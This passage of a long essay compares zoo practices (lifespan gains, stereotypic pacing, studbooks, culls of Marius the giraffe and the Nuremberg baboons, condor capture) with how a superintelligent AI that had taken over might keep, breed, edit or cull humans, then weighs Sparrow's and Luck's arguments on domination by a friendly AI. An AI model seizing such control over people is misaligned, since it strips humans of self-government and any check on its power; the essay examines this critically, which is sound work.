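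The improvement over time is large in some animals. Tidière, Colchero and colleagues (2023), in *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, analysed 8,864 harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Counting from age one, these animals now live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild. For most of them, zoo and wild life expectancy had been roughly similar before 1990. Deaths also became more concentrated in old age, which the researchers measured as

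lifespan equality = −ln(H)

where H is the average number of years that animals lose by dying when they do, divided by life expectancy. If animals with a life expectancy of 20 years lose 5 on average, H is 0.25 and equality is about 1.4. If death is equally likely at every age, H is 1 and equality is zero.

Nielsen, Mastromonaco and Roy found that life expectancy among 41,244 zoo-born big cats had risen by about 0.9 years per decade since 1874, and zoo-born lions now outlive wild ones.

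Comparisons between captive and wild animals depend on which wild population researchers choose. Some of the wild dolphins in the marine study came from a Florida lagoon where human activity has harmed their health, though dolphins from the Gulf of Mexico gave similar results. *An update on captive cetacean welfare* cites a life expectancy of 28.2 years for dolphins in American facilities, significantly higher than in two of three wild populations.

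The figures for infants need even more care. Tidière and colleagues put first-year death rates between 2005 and 2020 at no more than 26% in any of the four species they studied, including polar bears. Bandeli and colleagues put the rate for polar bears at 52% for 2010 to 2019, using the same zoo database. Tidière's team left out animals of unknown sex, most of which had died in their first year, and this probably explains much of the gap. If 40 of 100 cubs die before anyone records their sex, and 12 of the other 60 die later in their first year, the true rate is 52%. Leaving out the unsexed cubs gives 12 deaths among 60, or 20%.

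### Long lives in poor health

Polar bears show most clearly that animals can live long in captivity and still behave abnormally. Adults lived longer in zoos than in the wild throughout the period that Tidière and colleagues studied. Yet according to Bandeli and colleagues, the zoo bears that pace do so in a median of 52% of observations.

Captive animals can live long but unhealthy lives. In *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins*, Cristofari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that male penguins had a median lifespan of 20.7 years in zoos, compared with 13.5 in the wild. They also estimated the biological age of 30 zoo-born and 34 wild males from blood samples, using chemical marks on DNA that change over a lifetime. At the same calendar age, the zoo penguins were biologically 2.6 to 6.5 years older. Relative to the penguins' lifespan, this gap was comparable to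 extreme differences between human smokers and non-smokers.

Cristofari and colleagues compare this with modern human life, in which people eat well, move little and live long enough to become frail. All the sampled birds were still alive, so nobody knows whether the fastest-aging ones will die sooner. But if the pattern is real, zoo penguins live longer because the zoo keeps frail birds alive, and they are in worse physical condition than wild birds of the same age.

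*Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations* reports that great apes, our closest relatives, typically live longer in zoos than in the wild but are often overweight there. It recommends that zoos shift their focus from lengthening apes' lives to improving their health.

### Enrichment and choice

Zoos try to reduce stereotypies through enrichment, which means changing an animal's surroundings or routine to give it more to do. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, combined the published experiments on primates. They scored each one by

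E = (measures that improved − measures that got worse) / all measures

In one example, monkeys show less abnormal behaviour and more friendly contact, but also more aggression, and their activity stays the same. With two improvements and one decline across four measures, the score is (2 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. The score ignores the size of each change, so a slight drop in pacing counts as much as a complete stop.

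Training sessions scored best among the types of enrichment, and primates living alone benefited most. Enrichment can also do harm. In one experiment, the same feeding devices reduced stereotypies in brown lemurs but increased them in mona monkeys. Recordings of rainforest sounds helped gorillas at one institution and made no noticeable difference at another. *Enriching Zoo-Housed Ring-Tailed Lemurs (Lemur catta)* (Caselli, Messeri and colleagues, 2022) found that food puzzles and other additions reduced signs of stress in a group of lemurs observed for 107 hours.

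Carnivores also respond to enrichment, but only partly. Bandeli and colleagues report that feeding enrichment cuts pacing by about half on average. Once an animal has started pacing, keepers struggle to stop it without drugs such as Prozac. Some zoos now try giving animals more choice, for instance by linking enclosures so that the animals can decide where to be.

*Prevalence and determinants of stereotypic behaviours and physiological stress* found that tigers in Indian zoos showed fewer stereotypies when they had large enclosures, pools, company and keepers with a positive attitude. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that space isn't the root of the problem. The Indian study compared individual tigers, whereas Bandeli and colleagues were explaining why tigers as a species differ from, say, foxes. Larger enclosures may also help simply because they offer more places to choose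 from.

### How humans would fare

Humans are a very slow-living species. We mature late, have few children and survive for decades, so the zoo record suggests that safety alone would lengthen our lives less than it lengthens a fox's. People who now face hunger or war would gain the most. But zoos treat animals with medicine that humans already have, while a superintelligence might cure diseases that no doctor can, so the survival of elephants in zoos may be too pessimistic a guide to ours.

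Humans are much harder to place on the roaming scale. A villager who walks 10 kilometres a day within 20 square kilometres has a ratio of about 0.6, between a mink's and a coyote's. A nomad who walks just as far but uses 1,000 square kilometres a year has a ratio of 0.09, close to a wolf's. Because humans can live either way, range alone is a poor predictor of how they would take to confinement. The study also included no primates.

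The explanation for the ratio is more worrying for humans than the ratio itself. If roaming carnivores suffer because they can't make decisions, explore or solve problems, then humans would probably suffer too, since people do all three constantly. People also have strong social needs, so a protector that kept a few of them in separate, comfortable rooms would repeat the conditions in which primates benefit most from enrichment.

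A superintelligence could presumably provide plenty of company, puzzles and novelty. Giving people control would be harder, because the AI would have to let them make choices that affected their lives, including some it thought were mistakes. If it judged its success by life expectancy, it would have no reason to try, and people could live to 120 in its care while being as restless as captive polar bears.

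### Pressure on zoos and on an AI

Many zoos began as menageries where animals lived badly and died early, and outside pressure was part of why they improved. Tidière and colleagues trace the improvement for marine mammals partly to American laws of the 1960s and 1970s, then to shared standards and databases, and from the 1990s to better medicine, food and training. SeaWorld ended its orca breeding programme under pressure from animal rights groups after the film *Blackfish*. France and Spain have since banned keeping whales and dolphins for shows.

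Elephant-keeping changed under similar pressure. Mongabay's *Elephants die significantly earlier in zoos than in wild* (2008) reports that the Los Angeles city council halted work on a new elephant exhibit over concerns about how elephants fare in zoos. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* says the 2008 paper by Clubb and colleagues may have prompted many later studies and changes in management. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* reports that Britain introduced specific standards for elephants in 2012, and that zoo associations have repeatedly updated their guidelines since 2001.

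It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from outside pressure. Veterinary knowledge was advancing anyway, and zoos have their own reasons to keep expensive animals alive. But zoos also depend on visitors, who dislike seeing animals pace, and on governments, which can close an exhibit. Visitors can react only to what they see, so this pressure works better on pacing than on infant deaths or sore feet. The share of British zoo elephants with foot problems was about the same in 2021 as in 2006. *Despite Recent Changes Made to AZA Elephant Care Guidelines* (Schowe, 2026), Born Free USA's response to revised American standards, argues that the lives of elephants in American zoos still haven't meaningfully improved.

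An AI that had taken over would have no ticket sales to lose and no city council to answer to. The curious AI that Musk hopes for would still have a reason to let humans behave naturally. Scientists who study captive primates have the same reason, since a distressed monkey can give misleading results. Yet Duncan and Pillay describe the "standard housing" for research primates as racks of indoor cages with steel mesh floors, so scientists evidently consider the behaviour of caged monkeys natural enough for many questions.

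Unlike elephants, humans could explain what was wrong. That would make their welfare much easier to measure, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to act on their complaints. Unless rival AIs took the humans' side, people would have to put pressure on the companies building AI beforehand, while those companies still have customers to lose and courts to obey.

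## Control over numbers, breeding and traits

A zoo that keeps its animals healthy can run out of room, because healthy animals breed and rarely die. If an enclosure has room for 25 adult monkeys and each can expect 25 years of adult life, one place opens up each year on average. With ten females each raising an infant every two years, five young animals grow up each year and four of them have nowhere to live. The zoo can prevent births, send animals elsewhere or kill some of them. Better medicine worsens the shortage, since a place would open up only every two years if the adults lived twice as long.

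A protector that kept a limited number of humans would face the same tradeoff, because the longer it helped people live, the fewer children it could let them have.

### Studbooks and pairings

More than 350 European zoos and aquariums were running over 500 shared breeding programmes in July 2025 (van Oosterhout, Helsen and colleagues, 2026, *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations*). Each programme's coordinator uses a studbook (a register of every animal's parents, birth, transfers and death) to recommend which animals should breed and with whom.

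Coordinators rely mainly on mean kinship, which is an animal's average relatedness to every member of the population, including itself. The kinship of two animals is the probability that a copy of a gene picked at random from one comes from the same ancestral copy as one picked from the other. It is 1/4 for full siblings, 1/2 for an animal with itself and 0 for unrelated animals. Averaging over the whole population gives

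share of gene diversity kept = 1 − average mean kinship

where gene diversity is the chance that two copies of a gene picked at random from the population differ.

A population of five siblings and one unrelated animal shows what this means for its members:

| Population | Gene diversity kept |
|---|---|
| Five siblings and one unrelated animal | 77.8% |
| After one sibling dies | 78.0% |
| After the unrelated animal dies instead | 70.0% |

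A coordinator would breed the unrelated animal as soon as possible and let the siblings breed less. The death of a healthy sibling counts as a slight improvement, because it makes the survivors less alike on average.

Computer programs do these sums for real populations. *Applying the zoo model to conservation of threatened exceptional plant species* explains that zoos use them to even out how much each founder contributes to later generations. To improve pairings, European zoos have moved 68 male and 57 female white-naped mangabeys, a kind of monkey, since 1994. *White-naped mangabeys’ viable insurance population within European Zoo Network* lists reasons for a transfer that include fights, lack of space, poor breeding and "desired phenotypic traits", meaning the physical features that managers want.

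### Marius the giraffe

In February 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young male giraffe. Staff dissected him in front of a crowd that included children and fed him to the lions. In a statement quoted by WFAE (2014), the zoo said that his genes were "well represented in the breeding programme" and that its herd had no place for him.

BBC News' *Why did Copenhagen Zoo kill its giraffe?* gives more of the reasoning. A breeding group has one adult bull, so young males must leave at 18 to 24 months, before they start fighting. Marius wasn't particularly inbred, but his parents had already produced other calves, so he could add nothing new to the programme. Castrating him would have required sedation, and a sedated giraffe can break its neck when it falls. A newer contraceptive for females can be injected from a distance, but the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA) warned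 that some of these drugs can cause permanent infertility.

At least two zoos offered to take Marius, and a private buyer offered €500,000 for him. One of the zoos, Yorkshire Wildlife Park, belonged to EAZA, but it already had his older brother. Bengt Holst, Copenhagen's scientific director, thought the park should save the space for a "genetically more valuable giraffe". The programme's coordinator feared that a zoo outside the programme might sell Marius or his offspring to a circus.

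The bioethicist Peter Sandøe sympathised with the zoo. He told the BBC that fencing an animal in already takes away much of its natural behaviour, and that preventing it from breeding takes away more. International Business Times reported that Stine Jensen, of a Danish animal protection group, called the giraffe Marius "a waste product". The zoo described the need to cull giraffes as a positive sign, because it meant that the breeding programme was succeeding. These descriptions can both be true, since a successful programme produces animals that it can't use.

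Zoos don't have to run a studbook this way. According to National Geographic (2014), the American zoo association said such killings do not happen at its members' zoos, which plan breeding and exchange animals as needed. Its European counterpart said Copenhagen Zoo had broken none of its rules. By then the zoo had also killed four lions, including two cubs it expected other lions to kill, according to DW's *Giraffe killing defended* (2014).

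### The Nuremberg baboons

Nuremberg Zoo shot twelve healthy Guinea baboons on 29 July 2025. Its group had grown to 43 in an enclosure designed for 25 adults and their young. The zoo's *Baboon Population Management* attributes an increase in fights and bite wounds to the crowding. Staff and outside scientists chose the three males and nine females using decision trees based on age, sex, fitness and whether a female was pregnant or nursing. The zoo used bullets because lethal injection drugs would have made the meat dangerous to its lions and tigers.

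The zoo had been looking for alternatives since 2011. Only two other zoos had taken baboons, 16 in all. Contraceptives left females permanently infertile, so the zoo stopped using them in 2018. Sterilising the males wouldn't have worked, because a single fertile male could mate with every female. After the zoo announced in 2024 that it might kill some of the baboons, it received offers from four countries. It judged one place unsuitable and said the others had not provided enough information about how they would keep the animals.

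Animal welfare groups filed criminal complaints because German law forbids killing an animal without reasonable cause. Pro Wildlife called the killing avoidable and unlawful, and critics blamed the zoo for failing to manage its breeding, according to Euronews (2025). INSA's *Befragung in Deutschland* (2025), a poll commissioned by the animal rights group PETA, found that 69% of 2,008 respondents thought the killing wrong and 15% thought it right. Prosecutors had received almost 800 complaints by July 2026 and were still investigating, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026).

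The zoo's defence depends on the baboons' value as a reserve for a declining wild population. A reserve has to breed, and breeding produces more animals than the zoo has room for. But the zoo says nobody plans to release Guinea baboons, because there is no safe habitat for them. The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing* calls the purpose of such breeding questionable if the animals can live only in zoos. The zoo answers that if nobody breeds the animals now, there will be none to release when the habitat is ready. That is true, but it means killing animals now for a benefit that may never come.

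The cull doesn't seem to have helped the reserve much. European zoos had only 278 Guinea baboons, and Nuremberg killed about 4% of them at a time when EAZA wanted its zoos to make more room for the species. The 31 baboons left in the group benefited most clearly, since the zoo says they became calmer. So the conflict was partly between some baboons and others, in a group that the zoo had allowed to become overcrowded.

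In a statement published shortly before the cull, Nuremberg's zoo described the social side of reproduction as a basic need, which it could restrict to a justifiable degree because space was limited (Tiergarten Nürnberg, 2025). It gave much less weight to an animal's interest in staying alive. Holst took a similar view in Copenhagen, saying that what mattered was a good life, whether long or short. If a protector applied this to humans, people could have loving families and excellent food until they were no longer needed for breeding. They would then be killed, starting with those who had many brothers and sisters.

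### How few people a diversity target requires

Zoos also need to decide how much diversity is enough. In 1986 the biologist Michael Soulé and colleagues proposed that captive populations should keep 90% of their wild source's gene diversity for 200 years, and the first European programmes adopted this goal. The usual standard is now 90% for 100 years, according to *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs is critical*. The expected loss follows from a short formula:

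H(t)/H(0) = (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Here H(0) is the gene diversity at the start, H(t) is what remains after t generations, and Ne is the effective population size. Ne is the size of an idealised population that would lose diversity at the same rate as the real one. In the idealised population, everyone has the same chance of becoming a parent, and each member carries two copies of a gene, so there are 2Ne copies in all. The chance that two copies in the next generation come from the same parental copy is 1/(2Ne), which is the share of diversity lost each generation.

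Setting the left side to 0.9 and solving for Ne gives

Ne = 1 / (2 × (1 − 0.9^(1/t)))

If a human generation is 25 years, the zoo standard requires an effective population size (Ne) of about 19 for a century, or four generations, and about 190 for a thousand years, or forty generations. The headcount has to be larger because some people have many children and others have none. If Ne is 0.3 of the headcount, the standard requires roughly 65 people for a century and 630 for a thousand years.

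The ratio of 0.3 is an assumption. *Historical and Contemporary DNA Indicate Fisher Decline and Isolation* cites averages of 0.73 from a review of 13 species and 0.11 from a review of 102. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* gives 0.10 as the rule of thumb proposed for the UN's biodiversity targets. The choice changes the headcount considerably:

| Ne as a share of headcount | People needed for 100 years | People needed for 1,000 years |
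|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 26 | 260 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 630 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 1,900 |

*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024) recommends counting only living adults, so any children would be in addition to these numbers.

The calculation also assumes that the population stays the same size, mates at random, receives no newcomers and gains no new mutations, and that natural selection doesn't affect the genes in question. It assumes that the founders are unrelated and typical of humanity. Under these assumptions, a protector could meet the diversity target that good zoos set themselves while keeping about one person in 125 million. This isn't a forecast that an AI would keep 65 people, or that so few would last a century, since one epidemic could kill them all.

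Those people's descendants would be inbred even if the programme met its target. Losing 10% of gene diversity in this way over a century would mean an average inbreeding coefficient of 0.10, which is higher than that of a child of first cousins (0.0625) and slightly lower than that of a child of half-siblings (0.125).

Gene diversity also depends little on rare variants. Sixty-five people carry 130 copies of each gene. If a variant makes up one in 10,000 copies worldwide, the chance that at least one of them carries it is about 1.3%. Choosing only these 65 as founders would immediately lose nearly all such variants but reduce gene diversity by less than 1%. To have a 95% chance of including a particular variant this rare, the protector would need about 15,000 people, which is far more than 65 but still a tiny fraction of humanity.

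Genetic damage in a small population can take a long time to appear. van Oosterhout and colleagues ran 1,080 computer simulations of captive populations founded by 2, 5 or 20 animals. The damage became apparent only after about three generations, and the harm from inbreeding peaked at around ten. The populations never completely regained the fitness of their wild ancestors. At 25 years per human generation, three generations would be 75 years and ten would be 250, so a protector that checked on its humans after a century might find little wrong with them.

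Real programmes can also fall far short of the target. *Genetic monitoring in ex situ populations of the endangered primate Leontopithecus chrysopygus* predicts that captive black lion tamarins, a small Brazilian monkey, will keep 90% of their present genetic diversity for only about 20 years, or 10 to 15 if their numbers crash. A superintelligence could presumably run a better breeding programme. It could also use frozen eggs and sperm to restore lost variants, which would further reduce the number of living people it needed.

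### Adaptation to captivity

Even a well-run programme changes the animals it keeps, because those that cope best with captivity tend to leave the most offspring. Araki, Cooper and Blouin (2007) measured how fast this happens in steelhead, a trout that spawns in rivers and grows up at sea. They compared two groups of fish from the same Oregon hatchery. One group had two wild parents, while the other had one wild and one hatchery-raised parent. After the fish returned from the sea to spawn, the researchers used DNA to work out how many offspring each had produced.

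Both groups were raised the same way, so a difference between them was probably genetic. Araki and colleagues estimated that each generation in captivity reduced the fish's ability to reproduce in the wild by about 40%. If the loss compounds, about a fifth of the original ability would remain after three generations.

Frankham (2008), in *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs*, found the same problem in many other species. Captivity mainly favours rare gene variants that are harmful in the wild, so the more a population adapts to captivity, the worse it does after release. The surest remedy is to keep the population captive for as few generations as possible. Zoos also try to give every family a similar number of offspring. This slows the adaptation but, to Frankham's surprise, didn't make animals do better when they returned to the wild. *Comparison of genomic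 diversity and structure of sable antelope* lists adaptation to captivity as one possible reason so few reintroductions have succeeded.

Humans would probably change much more slowly than steelhead. A female steelhead lays thousands of eggs, nearly all of which die, so selection can be severe. People have few children, and under a competent protector most of those children would survive. Three human generations would also take 75 years. Still, a protector that let the calmest people have the most children would gradually make the population calmer, whether or not it intended to.

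Dogs show what happens when keepers change an animal's traits on purpose. Kennel clubs keep studbooks too, but breeders have used them to make each breed more uniform and to exaggerate the features they like. Evans and Adams (2010) surveyed British breeders and found that more than 80% of litters of Boston terriers, bulldogs and French bulldogs were born by caesarean section, largely because the puppies' heads are too big for their mothers. O'Neill and colleagues (2022) found that pugs in Britain were almost twice as likely as other dogs to have at least one disorder in a year. Most owners adore their pugs, partly for the flat faces that make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

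### The California condor

Total control has also saved species. Only 22 California condors were left in 1982, and biologists eventually decided to catch all of them. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, went to court to keep the last wild birds free and lost on appeal. Trappers caught the last one in April 1987, which brought the captive population to 27.

Zoos bred the condors according to a studbook and began releasing them in 1992. Keepers fed many of the chicks with hand puppets shaped like condor heads, so that the birds wouldn't get used to people. By the mid-2020s there were about 560 condors, more than 60% of them in the wild. The capture may well have been the only way to achieve this recovery.

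The free birds still depend on people. Condors swallow fragments of lead ammunition when they eat the remains of animals that hunters have shot. Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) found that about a fifth of California's free-flying condors had enough lead in their blood each year to need treatment. They called the recovery "deceptive", because the population would shrink again without constant care. Biologists therefore keep catching wild condors to test their blood. In 2023 bird flu killed 21 condors in Arizona and Utah, and the government began vaccinating the rest.

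Capturing every condor made sense because the species was about to die out. Humanity is in no such danger today, so the condor case doesn't justify capturing all of us. But people had caused most of the danger to the condors by shooting and poisoning them. An AI whose industry was about to make Earth uninhabitable could give the same justification for capturing every human, and by then it might be right.

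### Editing the protected

When vets treated captured California condors for parasites during the species' rescue, they probably wiped out a louse that lived only on those birds. Hardly anyone minded. Yudkowsky and Soares compared editing loneliness or music out of humans with altering the screwworm. In If Anyone Builds It, they add that an AI might make more complicated changes that nobody can predict, because its wish to preserve us would be mixed up with everything else it wanted.

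Conservationists have a norm of trying to keep a species as it was in the wild, which is why they count its loss from nature as a kind of extinction even when many survive in zoos. Breeding coordinators select for genetic variety instead of tameness or beauty, at least in principle, and condor keepers hid behind puppets so that chicks wouldn't get used to people. An AI with the same norm would leave human traits as they are, including those we value, such as our music, and those that make us suffer, such as our loneliness.

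It is unclear how well people would keep to the norm when they could gain by breaking it, because they have only recently learned to edit wild species. The older cases aren't encouraging. In the twentieth century, for example, American officials wiped out the screwworm in the United States, mainly to protect cattle, by releasing huge numbers of sterile flies. In 2025 Kaebnick and colleagues concluded in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* that deliberately wiping out a species could be acceptable, but only very rarely, and they treated the screwworm as a serious candidate. The same year, IUCN members narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species.

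Most proposals to edit wild species aim to protect people or livestock, or to help a threatened species survive. Philosophers have suggested redesigning predators to reduce suffering, but no conservation agency has adopted the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore overestimate how much people would want to tidy up nature, though agencies with far better tools might want to do more of it.

Humans have mostly tried to keep condors as they were, but have reshaped dogs to suit themselves because people live with dogs. An AI that only wanted to watch what humanity does would have a reason to keep us as we are. One that talked to us every day, or wanted us as company, would have more reason to breed or edit us into something it found pleasant. The resulting people might be content, and if the AI had removed their wish for anything else, asking them would not reveal that anything was missing.

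## The loss of self-government under a kind protector

An AI that cared about humans might never breed or edit them. It could keep them healthy, let them raise families as they pleased and interfere so rarely that most people forgot about it. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would be happy with a life like that. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and to be "taken care of all the time". Earlier that year he had wondered gloomily whether humans would end up as gods, pets or ants. By June he had come round to the idea of being a pet, and he told his audience that he now fed his dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he hoped the machines would treat him.

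In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from Minsky's remark about pets and argues that people kept as pets by an AI would not be free, however well it looked after them.

### Sparrow's argument

Slightly simplified, Luck's summary of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
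3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second depends on what freedom is, and here Sparrow follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose 1997 book *Republicanism* revived the old Roman idea that a free person is one who has no master. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that

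- it has the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Because the first condition is about capacity, a power counts even if nobody uses it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only until the rider decides otherwise. "Arbitrary" in the second condition means that the stronger party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the interests and opinions of those affected. The interference need not be random or cruel. Under the third condition, domination can be partial. An employer might dominate a worker's choice of holidays but not the choice of religion.

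Many people have a different idea of freedom, on which you are free as long as nobody actually stops you from doing what you want. The two ideas disagree about some ordinary cases:

| Case | Does it interfere? | Could it interfere at will? | Free if nobody interferes | Free in Pettit's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind owner who gives a dog the run of the house | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Democratic government that collects taxes | Yes | No | Less so | Yes |
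| Friendly AI that leaves people alone | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The government in the second row is idealized. It takes people's money, but they can demand reasons, challenge the decision in court, vote the government out and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

Sparrow argues that even an AI that interfered only in people's interests would have arbitrary power over them, as a benevolent dictator does, because they couldn't resist a decision they disagreed with. He sees some merit in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that an AI could find out what people want and then carry it out, rather like a civil service. But nobody could make a superintelligence keep consulting people, so they would still depend on its goodwill.

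Sparrow thinks it would not be enough to build an AI that never wants to turn against humans. Its design would have to make it impossible for the AI to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also points out that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be slightly wrong.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", the test of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He writes that people living under a superintelligence would have every reason to flatter it, much as dogs work to please whoever feeds them. They would also find it hard to make plans while worrying about how the AI would react. He suggests that many women and many employees already know what this is like.

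The eyeball test is the weakest part of Sparrow's case because it measures how people feel. He assumes that people usually have an accurate sense of who has power over them. They wouldn't under Tegmark's hidden "protector god", and could look everyone they met in the eye while being completely dominated.

### Whether unused power matters

A more serious objection is that Pettit's definition may leave nobody free. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of your neighbours could always band together and overpower you, and that no constitution can remove that capacity. If the capacity to interfere is enough to make people unfree, everyone is already unfree.

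Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, which is probably the best reply to Simpson's objection. Neighbours who want to overpower someone have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust that nobody will back out, while a superintelligence wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. So the objection makes it hard to say that a friendly AI would take people from complete freedom to none, but they could still lose a great deal of freedom.

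Other critics, among them the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, you have lost very little freedom if a powerful neighbour will almost certainly leave you alone. An AI with a one in a million chance of ever interfering with you would then leave you freer than any existing government does.

Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer still has to explain why the chance would stay so low. Wolves, Gulf whales and gorillas all lost some protection when their protectors wanted something else, and even a small yearly risk of this adds up over centuries. The protections that held best had courts or determined outsiders behind them. People who reject Pettit's theory therefore still have a strong reason to want some check on the AI's power as insurance, whereas Sparrow thinks the absence of a check is already a loss.

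### Luck's reply

Luck, also a philosopher, replaces the superintelligence in the argument with God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could stop or remove him. God also fails the eyeball test. So if the argument works, people should hope that God doesn't exist.

Replying that God is perfectly good doesn't help, since Sparrow has already said that benevolence doesn't remove domination. Replying that God is incapable of wanting to do wrong doesn't help either. Sparrow suspected that a mind with such hardwired limits might not be a genuine agent, but philosophers who believe in a perfectly good God don't usually think this incapacity stops him from being one.

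Anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first. Perhaps people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could stop them from doing something terrible. He imagines a future in which humans grow rich and decadent with the help of an AI that can't act against their interests. They come to fear that aliens will threaten their luxury, and destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In a second version, the AI can overrule them and steps in before they attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates humanity. He calls freedom "optimal" when people have as much of it as possible while leaving room for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to.

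Luck's everyday example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power over their children that nobody controls, because removing it completely would also remove the intimacy and care that children need. Luck adds that a good dominator would tolerate a lot. It would step in when a parent burned a child with a cigarette, but not when a parent scolded a child too harshly.

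The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* that he didn't want there to be a God, and he would presumably accept the conclusion that Luck finds awkward. The cases also differ in a large practical way, because God is good by definition, whereas a company would have to make an AI good with methods that might fail. Luck accepts this and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

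The comparison with parenting supports the case for a kind protector less than it seems to. Children grow up, so a parent's power ends after about eighteen years, and until then a court can remove a child from an abusive parent. People under a superintelligence would have neither safeguard, so their position would be closer to that of an adult whose guardian answers to no court.

But Luck is right that freedom isn't the only thing worth wanting. Most people would give up some freedom to prevent an atrocity, and probably to cure cancer too. Sparrow himself says there might be circumstances in which humanity should agree to become an AI's pet. Both therefore agree that a friendly AI would take away some freedom and that large enough benefits could make up for it. They disagree about how large the loss is, and neither offers a way to measure it.

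### Wild animals as sovereign communities

A weaker population can have other relationships with a stronger one besides being its pet. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply ideas about citizenship to animals. They think that dogs, cows and other domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens, and that humans who know them well should interpret what they want. In their view, animals such as pigeons and rats, which live among people without belonging to them, should have a right to stay but fewer claims on human help. Wild animals should be sovereign communities, with a right to their territory and to run their own lives there.

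They consider a community of animals sovereign, even without political institutions, if it can meet the ordinary challenges of its life, such as finding food and raising young, and if outsiders running its affairs would harm it. In an ordinary nature reserve, by contrast, the government still owns the land, manages the animals and can redraw the boundary to allow oil drilling.

A protector that accepted this couldn't settle in the community's territory, take the resources under it, or control the inhabitants' reproduction as a zoo controls its animals' breeding. If its roads or waste harmed the inhabitants, it would have to reduce the damage and compensate them for what it couldn't avoid. It could help in a disaster, as countries send aid after an earthquake, but only in ways that left the community able to manage by itself afterwards.

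The philosopher Oscar Horta objected that most wild animals die very young. A cod lays millions of eggs, and on average only a couple survive to breed. Horta compared wild animal communities to failed states, where outsiders may have a duty to intervene. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that intervention on the scale needed would turn nature into a permanently managed zoo.

Humans are much better candidates for sovereignty than cod, since fewer than 4% of children now die before the age of five. But an AI that could prevent all of those deaths might consider even that rate too high, and see a human country much as Horta sees a shoal of cod. It would then have a decent argument for taking over the hospitals.

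Sovereignty is probably the most attractive form of protection for the people living under it. It doesn't answer Sparrow's objection, though, because an AI that granted humans a territory could take it back. Small countries with powerful neighbours have the same worry and deal with it through treaties and allies.

### The Aboriginal protection boards

Unlike protected animals, people who have lived as wards of a stronger state can say what it was like. Australia has some of the best-documented cases, because its governments wrote the guardianship into law and former wards later described it to a national inquiry.

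The colony of Victoria passed the *Aboriginal Protection Act 1869 (Vic)* for the "Protection and Management" of Aboriginal people. The act let the governor make rules about where any Aboriginal person had to live, on what terms they could work for Europeans, how officials would share out their earnings, and who would have the care and custody of their children. The blankets and clothes that the protection board gave out were on loan and remained the Queen's property. Anyone who sheltered an Aboriginal person who had no certificate or work contract risked a £20 fine or up to three months in prison, except in emergencies. If there was no better evidence, a magistrate could decide whether someone was Aboriginal by looking at them.

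The act is only three pages long and doesn't mention marriage, but it left the details to regulations. Documenting Democracy, an online collection of Australia's founding documents, describes how the board's powers grew to cover what jobs people could do and whom they could spend time with or marry. The board lasted until 1957, according to Find & Connect, a guide to the records of Australian children's institutions.

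Other governments did much the same. According to the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, South Australia had made its Protector of Aborigines the legal guardian of Aboriginal children in 1844. By 1911 the Northern Territory and every state except Tasmania had put a chief protector or a board in charge of Aboriginal people's welfare, according to a summary on the legal database AustLII. In some of them, the chief protector's rights over a child replaced the parents'. Governments also held Aboriginal workers' wages "in trust". OERu's *Protection Acts*, a university course page, says that many workers never received the money and that governments or corrupt officials often took it.

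The wards did protest, and sometimes they won. At Coranderrk, a reserve near Melbourne, Aboriginal families built a successful farm whose hops won a prize in 1881. When the board wanted to move them, they petitioned, walked to the city to see ministers, and gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, and the government agreed to keep the reserve. Then in 1886 it changed the definition of who was Aboriginal, so that most people of mixed descent under about 35 had to leave the reserves. Coranderrk lost most of the adults who worked the farm, and the government closed it in 1924. Pettit says power is not arbitrary if people can effectively contest it. The families could contest a decision, but not effectively, because the board's allies in parliament could change the rules afterwards.

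The boards' worst power was to take children. *Bringing them Home* (1997), the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's report on a national inquiry, draws on evidence from 535 Indigenous people. Officials were especially keen to take children with lighter skin. One witness remembered adults rubbing the children with charcoal and animal fat every morning so that police looking from a distance would see only dark-skinned children. If visitors arrived at a camp unexpectedly, the adults hid children in flour bags.

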